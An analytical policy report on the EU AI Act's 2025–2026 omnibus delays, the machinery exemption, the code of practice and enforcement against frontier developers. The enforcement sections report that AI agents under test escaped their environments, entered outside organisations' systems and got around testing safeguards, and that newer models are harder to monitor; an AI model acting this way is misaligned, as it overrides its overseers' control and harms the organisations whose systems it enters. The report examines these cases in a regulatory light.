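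A delay can also prolong the problem it is meant to solve. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, called the debate a "vicious circle" in which governments might put off naming their supervisory authorities. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, saw a risk that industry, which helps to write the standards, might slow down if the deadline moved. Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss, was frustrated because Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. Zenner thought the EU should now apply the law as well as it could instead of giving way at the first opposition.

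Some critics objected more to other possible changes than to the new dates. Before the proposal appeared, three non-profit organisations wrote to Virkkunen that its changes would "go far beyond mere simplification" and weaken data protection as well as the AI Act. Members of the Parliament told Armangau and Genovese that reopening the law could increase risks for consumers and mainly benefit large American companies. Opponents ranged from the Left group to some members of the liberal Renew group, which includes Macron's party.

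These objections are stronger against deleting duties than against postponing them. A missing standard is a good reason to postpone duties until it is ready, but not to remove the fundamental-rights assessment. After July 2025, it was also a poor reason to delay the rules for models, because the code of practice by then gave developers the guidance they had lacked.

### The Commission's proposal and the governments' replies

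The European Commission presented the digital omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. It linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other guidance. Once the Commission confirmed that these were adequate, companies would have six months to comply for listed uses and twelve for products. Without that confirmation, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. For listed uses, this meant a delay of up to 16 months, four more than France and Germany had asked for.

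Many governments disliked the flexible start because companies could not plan around it, and the Council replaced it with the two final dates. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), an internal paper with replies from 21 governments, shows how far France, Germany and Italy differed on the details. Germany also preferred fixed dates, but still wanted only 12 months for both groups. It had missed the deadline for naming national authorities the previous August, and asked for a later one, or at least a pause before the Commission took states to court.

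The three governments disagreed about a public register. Under the Act, a provider may decide that its system is not high-risk even though it falls within a listed area such as hiring, but it must then register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty. France agreed and called the paperwork disproportionate. Germany wanted to keep the duty because supervisors would otherwise not know which systems were in use, and argued that registering took little effort compared with the assessment companies had to make anyway. Italy also wanted to keep it, and the final law retains it.

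France also wanted stricter rules in some areas. It asked for bans on AI systems designed to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and for the EU's general cybersecurity law to apply in addition to the AI Act's own requirements. It also wanted to clarify that states could impose fines for breaches not covered by the Act's list of penalties.

Italy's position is easily confused with that of Mario Draghi, the best-known Italian in the debate, who did not speak for its government. In September 2025 Draghi, a former prime minister who had written an influential EU report on competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk rules and described the AI Act as "a source of uncertainty", according to Kroet and Genovese (2025). A later Euronews article mistakenly called him Italy's prime minister. Giorgia Meloni's government was less conspicuous. In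 its comments of February 2026 it kept the new dates for high-risk systems and asked for no change to the duties of model developers.

Italy's main request for extra time was for its own authorities, to postpone the regulatory sandboxes for supervised testing until December 2027, because officials could not give useful advice without standards. It also opposed cutting the information that companies put in the register, especially their reasons for considering a system not high-risk. Both requests suit a government that had given its agencies new supervisory work and almost no new money. Italy therefore supported the delay in practice, but wanted the authorities to know more about the systems they would later supervise.

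### Machine makers, Merz and the deal of May 2026

Machine makers wanted a change in how the AI Act covers their products, as well as extra time. The Act divides regulated products into two groups. For cars and aircraft, the EU adds AI requirements to each product's existing law, and companies mostly don't have to apply the AI Act directly. For machines, medical devices, toys and lifts, companies had to follow both the AI Act and the product law. Orgalim, which represents Europe's engineering industries, proposed moving the whole second group into the first.

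In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE (2026), another industry lobby, urged the Parliament and the Council to pass the delay quickly but take more time to review the Act's structure. It said makers of machines and medical technology were already struggling with overlapping checks. Siemens and ASML also called for relief for machines. Both companies have an interest in frontier AI, but this demand concerned the products they sell.

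The Parliament was more receptive than the Council. In amendments adopted on 26 March, it supported lighter AI Act duties for products that other safety laws already cover, and proposed that the Commission fill any gaps by updating those laws. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gave medical devices, radio equipment and toys as examples of these products. The Council, which had adopted its position two weeks earlier, did not want to go as far as the Parliament.

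Merz took industry's side on 19 April, when he opened the Hanover industrial fair with a speech to machine makers. He promised to try to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", according to Rinke and Burger, in *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*. He thought AI for consumers needed less freedom. He argued that the Act's drafters had not foreseen how widely companies would use AI. That was a better argument against the rules for models, which lawmakers had written in a hurry after ChatGPT, than against applying safety rules to machines.

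Four days later the member states refused to weaken the rules for industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Germany's chancellor was then closer to the Parliament's position than to the Council's. The negotiators had expected to reach an agreement by the end of April but did not, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributed the delay to the dispute over regulated products. Without an agreement, the duties for listed uses would begin on 2 August with no standards in place.

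On 6 May, the member states' ambassadors moved closer to the Parliament's position on machinery, with French support. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Under the deal, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery but still applies directly to the other products. For medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft, the Commission can limit the Act's application where the product law contains similar AI requirements.

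This was less than Germany had asked for. In its February comments, it had proposed that companies complying with the matching rules in any of these product laws would automatically satisfy the AI Act. Spain supported the idea if those rules were just as detailed. Under the final law, the Commission decides where an overlap exists, so a medical device maker has to wait for that decision, while a machine maker already has its exemption.

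The European Consumer Organisation regretted the weaker law, and CCIA thought lawmakers should have gone further. Germany's main industry federation, the BDI, welcomed the result for machines in *AI Act Omnibus* but warned that companies in many other sectors still faced overlapping requirements. The Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline it was meant to move.

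| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for AI in machines | 2 August 2027 | No longer apply directly; requirements to follow under machinery law |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
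| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that create sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of GPAI model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce the model rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

### A factory robot before and after the omnibus

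A robot arm that works beside people shows what the exemption for machines changes. Suppose a German company fits the arm with a camera and a machine-learning system that stops the arm when a hand comes too close. The system protects workers from injury, so it is a safety component. EU machinery law requires an outside body to examine safety components that learn from data, and this requirement makes the system high-risk under the AI Act.

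Under the 2024 version of the Act, the manufacturer would have had to follow both laws from August 2027. Machinery law would have required it to identify the arm's hazards, reduce them and have the safety system examined. The AI Act would have added rules on training data, automatic records, human oversight and a quality management system, and required an assessment of risks to fundamental rights. Much of this would have been the same work in a different format. Germany complained in its comments that a company might need two slightly different quality management systems for one product.

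The manufacturer now follows machinery law alone. The Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that law, and Ahmadi and Haas (2026) explain that protection is meant to stay equivalent. Until there are specific standards for AI in machines, the manufacturer can use standards written for the AI Act where they cover the same requirements. It still has to assess the robot's risks according to the current state of technology, and it could be liable for an injury if it doesn't.

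The BDI slightly overstated the change when it said that AI in machines is no longer automatically high-risk. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission's additional requirements will apply to AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, so the category still matters even though the Act's duties no longer apply directly. How much work manufacturers save depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

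The exemption also has limits. If the factory's owner used the camera images to rate how fast each worker works, the rating software would fall under the listed employment uses, and the duties for it would apply from December 2027. The fundamental-rights assessment is more useful for such software than for an emergency stop. If the robot understood spoken instructions through a large model from OpenAI or Mistral, the model's developer would keep all its duties, because the exemption covers machines but not the models inside them.

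### What the omnibus left in place for frontier models

The omnibus did not include the new classification criteria Germany had requested. It kept the threshold of 10^25 operations and the duties to test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It did not give developers extra time or lower the fines.

Supervision of the products that developers build on their own models became more centralised. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final text, lists the AI Office's larger enforcement role among the eight main changes. A developer such as Mistral may find one supervisor more convenient than 27, but governments that wanted to protect it from Brussels are unlikely to have chosen this change.

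Two other changes affect the same companies' products. Operators of image generators must prevent the sexual images that the new ban covers. The ban followed the spread of such images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI. Operators of older systems must mark AI-generated content by 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

In its most interesting comment on models, France opposed the Commission's plan to give up its power to make a code of practice valid throughout the EU by an implementing act. Such an act is a detailed rule on which a committee of national officials votes. France wanted to keep these acts because they involve member states directly in decisions whose costs they bear. A committee vote is one of the few ways a government can influence how the Commission applies the model rules, and France sought that influence without asking for weaker rules.

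The governments had fewer reasons to attack the model rules than in 2023. The duties already applied, Mistral had promised to sign the code, and most of the other developers concerned were American. German machine makers did not bear these duties, so they had little to gain from relaxing them, and as customers they could use the documentation. No minister gave these reasons, but together they explain why Germany focused its influence on machinery and gave up its request on classification.

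### Denmark, Czechia, Sweden and Poland

None of these four countries has a company comparable to Mistral, yet their governments asked for at least as much delay as France and Germany did, and generally asked earlier.

| State | Main requests | Part of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | Two-year delay, June 2025 | Rules not yet in force, possibly including those for models |
| Sweden | Pause, June 2025; grace period, July 2025 | The Act in general; later high-risk duties |
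| Denmark | Pause, October 2025 | High-risk duties |
| Poland | Delay where standards or codes are missing, June 2025; no fines for 6 or 12 months, September 2025 | High-risk duties, and model duties if the code was late |
| Germany | One-year delay, October 2025 | High-risk duties, plus new criteria for frontier models |
| France | One-year delay, November 2025 | High-risk duties |
| Italy | Agreement to the new dates and later sandboxes, February 2026 | High-risk duties and sandboxes |

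Czechia asked for the longest pause, with its deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalírek, requesting two years at the June 2025 meeting. According to Andrews, he meant all the rules that did not yet apply, which would have included the duties for general-purpose models, but heise online reported that he meant only some of them. If Andrews is right, Czechia, which had no frontier developer, asked for more relief for such developers than the French or German government did.

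Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson was the first head of an EU government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He called the rules "confusing" because they were taking effect without common standards, and raised the matter with other EU leaders in late June. In 2026 Sweden strongly supported the new dates. It also wanted to go further than the Commission's proposal by freeing companies from both registering and documenting systems they considered not high-risk.

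Stage Olsen of Denmark first called for a reform of data protection law and a moratorium on new digital rules. In October, when Denmark held the Council presidency, she defended a pause in the high-risk duties as the core of simplification. Denmark also wanted to help companies in ways other than giving them more time, and in its 2026 comments it asked the Commission to publish its guidelines at least six months before the duties began.

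Poland set the most precise conditions. Standerski said that the model rules should also wait if the code of practice was not ready, but he opposed an unconditional pause (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*). The code came out in July, so his condition for delaying the model rules no longer applied. In September Poland proposed suspending fines for high-risk systems while letting authorities keep their other powers. By early 2026 it opposed, as a "red line", giving developers six more months to mark AI-generated content, arguing that voters needed protection from fakes. It offered three months as a compromise, and the final extension was four.

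Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported a pause, according to Stieffatre. Spain was more reserved. Its digital minister, Óscar López, said the task was to synchronise clocks, not stop them. Austria still preferred to keep the original dates in 2026 and delay only the fines, so that authorities could guide companies in the meantime.

This weakens the idea that France and Germany wanted a delay because they had AI developers to protect. Governments with and without such companies worried about the late standards, and the duties in question fell mostly on employers, banks and manufacturers, which every member state has. Industry interests explain the exemption for machines much better than they explain the delay. Germany was the most open supporter of the exemption, its machine makers had asked for it, and the German chancellor promised at their trade fair to fight for it.

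### The Franco-German request of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, ten days before the AI omnibus took effect, the Franco-German Ministerial Council used its joint conclusions to call for "more ambition" in the remaining negotiations on simplification omnibuses, especially on digital and environmental law, "while maintaining relevant standards and policy goals". The two governments set up a high-level working group to help conclude those talks quickly. The remaining digital negotiations mainly concerned data protection, data sharing and cybersecurity, since the Council of the EU had already adopted the AI omnibus.

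A second request could affect the AI Act again. The Commission is reviewing how the EU's digital laws work together, in what it calls a "Digital Fitness Check". France and Germany expected the review to produce measurable gains in competitiveness and a real reduction in paperwork, especially for smaller companies and start-ups. They asked business organisations to report regularly on rules that still need simplifying, and wanted the Commission to present new proposals as early as its 2027 work programme.

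In the conclusions, the two governments did not ask to weaken the duties for frontier models. They agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together, which MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reported the same day. They also asked for a mechanism to stop the EU from adding unnecessary costs while it negotiates new laws. Such a mechanism could restrain future AI rules, including any that the Parliament might want to add for frontier models.

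## Enforcement of the frontier-model rules and the new national AI safety institutes

The Commission gained the power to enforce the frontier-model rules on 2 August 2026 and needed it almost immediately. That summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI and Anthropic entered the computer systems of outside organisations, and the Commission had to find out whether the two companies had broken the law. France, Germany and Italy, which had asked in 2023 for codes of conduct without sanctions, had to decide how to respond.

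### The code of practice of July 2025

Developers had known for a year what the Commission would expect of them, because the code of practice describes it in detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code for the AI Office, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, researchers and civil society groups.

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form for providers to describe their model, its training process and the energy used. The copyright chapter requires providers to make their web crawlers respect rights holders' opt-outs, not bypass paywalls, and give authors a contact for complaints. These two chapters apply to all GPAI providers. The third, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

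A provider that follows the safety chapter starts with a written framework for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. It then examines each model for at least four risks:

- that the model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- that it could help them carry out serious cyberattacks;
- that it could manipulate people on a large scale;
- that humans could lose control of it.

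The provider tests the model, compares the results with limits it has set in advance, and adds safeguards where the model exceeds them. It must also protect the weights from theft. By the time it releases the model, it must send the AI Office a report on the risks it found and its reasons for accepting them.

Providers set the limits themselves, which leaves them a lot of freedom. The main outside check is that independent evaluators should also test the model. A provider can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it can't find qualified evaluators.

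The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, whereas the Act only requires reports "without undue delay". A provider has five days to send a first report after a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days after a death.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Aleph Alpha signed too, so both it and Mistral, the companies critics had blamed for the joint paper, accepted a more demanding code than the paper had proposed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

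Governments could comment on the drafts through the European AI Board, mostly in private, so it is hard to tell what France, Germany and Italy asked for. All three sit on the Board, which endorsed the finished code in August 2025 as an adequate way to comply.

Companies' influence on the drafting is better documented, but disputed. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had privileged access and had weakened the code, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Both accounts could be accurate, since developers were a small minority of the participants but had their own workshops with the drafters.

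| | Codes proposed in the joint paper, 2023 | Code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Mandatory for all developers | Voluntary way to comply with binding duties |
| Basis | Developers' best practices | Draft by independent experts, endorsed by the Commission and the AI Board |
| Main document | Model card | Documentation form; for systemic-risk models, also a safety framework and a risk report |
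| Testing | Developers' own results | Developers' own tests, usually with outside evaluators |
| Incidents | Companies could report a developer's breaches | Developers report serious incidents within days |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines for breaching the Act, from August 2026 |

The 2025 code answers the three governments' objection to "un-tested norms". Experts can revise a code without reopening the law, so they can drop tests that prove useless. But the governments had wanted this flexibility instead of binding duties, while the EU used it to fill in the details of such duties.

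### The Commission's powers and the people who use them

Before issuing an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can also fine a company for giving false or incomplete answers or for refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe.

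The AI Office has relied mainly on technical "compliance dialogues" since 2025 and expected to hold more after August 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

Companies also have the right to comment in writing on the Commission's preliminary findings and to see its file, and the Commission must act within limitation periods, according to a summary of the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). These rules entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers they govern. They slow down fines but make them more likely to survive a challenge in court.

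People outside the AI Office can help it find violations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 people in the months before enforcement began, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the staff who evaluate models.

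The office also has outside help. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has joined as its lead scientific adviser. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. Even so, the office's 40 staff have to oversee dozens of providers, the largest of which can assign more than 40 people to a single model.

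### From information requests to a possible formal case

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to Cornelißen. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

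On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about one of the summer's cases. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the Commission received it. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the case for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. On 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model.

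The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen named neither company when she described the requests to the Scientific Panel on 9 October. The requests partly concerned whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. The panel held a special meeting that day on loss of control, whether humans can still monitor new models, and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

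In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has fined nobody under the model rules so far, and no provider has had to withdraw a model.

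### Whether the Act covers testing before release

The incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and the AI Act may not apply to such tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October, three weeks after Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reported similar doubts among legal experts.

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. This is sensible because a developer may train many experimental versions of a model and discard most of them, and applying the law to every version would create a great deal of paperwork for models that are never sold. On this reading, the Act does not cover a model that escapes during a test and has never been on sale, however much damage it does. The victims could still go to the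 police or sue under other laws.

The Commission can respond that Article 55 requires providers of frontier models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code of practice supports this interpretation, because its signatories agreed to manage risks over a model's whole life, including before release. But the code is voluntary and cannot widen the scope of the law.

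The exclusion covers only testing before a model goes on the market, so a company that tests a model it already sells in the EU probably can't rely on it. It also doesn't cover tests "in real world conditions". An agent that reaches another organisation's servers is operating in the real world, but its developer can reply that it had planned a closed test. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out an AI *system* for its intended purpose, which fits a hospital trial of diagnostic software much better than an agent escaping its test environment.

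The Commission's case is therefore stronger for models that were already on sale than for unreleased ones. If the Commission fines a company, the EU's Court of Justice can review the decision and settle the question. In October 2025 Germany had asked for the research exemption to cover real-world tests as well. That change would have helped OpenAI and Anthropic in this dispute, though Germany was probably not considering escaping agents when it made the request.

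The incidents also count against the three governments' 2023 argument that the risks lie in how people apply AI. In the summer of 2026 the harm came from models still being tested, before any bank, hospital or employer had chosen a use for them. The final Act has a rule for developers at that stage, although it is disputed, while a law that regulated only applications would have had none.

### INESIA, DE-AISI and Italy's cybersecurity agency

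France created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025, days before the Paris summit. It is a partnership rather than a new agency, and brings together specialists from the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's national security office and the economy ministry steer it jointly. The economy ministry, which had resisted rules for Mistral, therefore helps run an institute that studies the dangers of models like Mistral's. This could make the institute cautious about criticising a national champion, but it also gives the ministry technical advice from outside the companies.

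Germany followed in June 2026, when its National Security Council, a body of senior ministers chaired by the chancellor, approved a German AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). The institute's task is to help the government judge the opportunities and risks of AI and to exchange findings with similar institutes abroad.

The German industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the decision and said the institute should focus on frontier models and on new systemic risks to Germany's security and sovereignty, leaving workers' rights, consumer protection, data protection and ethics to existing bodies. It also wanted funding at least equal to that of Britain's institute, so that DE-AISI could hire leading researchers from abroad. In 2023 Bitkom had supported the joint paper and opposed a special tier for the largest models. It now accepted that frontier models pose risks of their own, but asked the state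 to study those risks and did not mention new duties for developers.

Neither institute was created in response to the summer's incidents. INESIA was 18 months old when OpenAI disclosed its case in July 2026, and the German decision came weeks before that disclosure. Earlier concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, may have influenced the German government. Members of the European Parliament were already asking whether the AI Office had the expertise to deal with the model.

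On 17 July the Franco-German Ministerial Council agreed that the two institutes would share best practices, exchange expertise and contribute to "European efforts in this field". MLex reported that the two governments meant their wider AI partnership to complement EU and UN frameworks. The agreement has no budget or joint testing programme, and it gives neither institute a right to examine a model.

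An institute that cannot demand access to models depends on developers to grant it. Developers often do, because free testing by skilled outsiders is useful to them, but they decide which model to share, when and for how long. Only the Commission can order access. If French and German specialists took part in its evaluations, they would add expertise that the AI Office is short of. The national institutes would then be helping to enforce rules that both governments had opposed.

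Italy's closest equivalent is the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN), which supervises AI systems on the Italian market, a different task from measuring what a frontier model can do. Italy was not part of the Franco-German agreement, but it could still benefit from the Commission's evaluations.

### Calls for global oversight

In early September, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, reacted to the incidents by calling for an international authority modelled on nuclear oversight, saying "The risks are real", according to *Wildberger fordert globale KI-Behörde nach Vorbild der Atomaufsicht* (2026). Ten months earlier he had recommended that companies build AI products first and check them carefully afterwards. At the end of September he again warned about autonomous AI and demanded more safety from the companies, as *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026)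 reported.

The obvious model for his proposal is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements with individual states, and it can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it cannot fine anyone. The Commission already has stronger powers over AI developers inside the EU. But a global authority could in principle inspect laboratories in California or Hangzhou even if their models were not sold in Europe. It could also test models before release if the treaty allowed it, which would close the gap that lawyers see in the AI Act.

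Such a treaty would need the United States to join, but Donald Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Uuk, citing POLITICO, reported that Virkkunen acknowledged Washington's opposition but promised to keep seeking an agreement. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the EU renewed its efforts through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to work with Congress on global AI governance but expected it to take time.

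Finland and Norway made the most concrete diplomatic attempt. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited security flaws. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the leaders asked for binding safety measures. The initiative also seeks an international body to monitor AI safety.

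Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined the initiative at its launch, including those of Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia and the Netherlands, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). It was led by two smaller countries, Finland and Norway, the latter outside the EU, rather than by France, Germany or Italy. The EU has since backed the initiative, Uuk reported. The EU's support does not bind any member state and is poor evidence of how far Macron, Merz or Meloni would accept new duties for developers.

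### Evaluation and diplomacy without new duties

Wildberger's proposal for worldwide supervision of model developers is the clearest departure from the joint paper. Nuclear inspectors check the material itself, whether a state says it is for power stations or for weapons. An AI authority that worked the same way would examine the technology as well as its uses, and the three governments had said the EU should not regulate the technology itself. The German minister's party had also found the AI Act too strict for model developers.

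It is too early to call this a reversal. A global authority would place no burden on German companies until states had agreed on a treaty, and a minister can support one while still asking Brussels for lighter rules. It is also reasonable to prefer global rules, because European rules cannot stop a developer from training a dangerous model elsewhere. Wildberger may well be sincere, but his government's actions on the binding rules that already exist will be better evidence of its position.

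The institutes fit the 2023 position more easily. The three governments accepted a supervisor then and wanted time to learn which norms worked, and an evaluation institute is a reasonable way to do that. Neither INESIA nor DE-AISI can stop a developer from releasing a model. By setting them up, France and Germany have taken the dangers of frontier models more seriously than in 2023, but they have not added a legal duty to reduce those dangers.

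Since August, others have made the clearest demands for a stricter approach. Some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability rules to the Act. In November, three non-profits (the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote to the EU's heads of government, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they asked the EU to enforce the Act and the code fully, using fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what developers report about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend largely on the companies' own declarations.

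In response to that letter, Macron, Merz and Meloni could strengthen the frontier rules without amending them, by supporting more staff for the AI Office in the EU budget or lending it experts from the national institutes. Wildberger directed his September demands at AI companies and other governments. In July, before enforcement began, France and Germany asked for further simplification of EU digital law, and have not withdrawn that request. The Commission has not decided whether to propose stricter rules and worries about the economic cost if other countries do not follow, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarised.

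The AI Board met on 18 November, while the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials heard an update on technological developments, but the experiences member states shared were about AI literacy, regulatory sandboxes, market surveillance and banned practices, all of which national authorities handle themselves. The Board expects to meet again in early March 2027. That would be its first meeting under rules that let it elect its chair for a two-year term.
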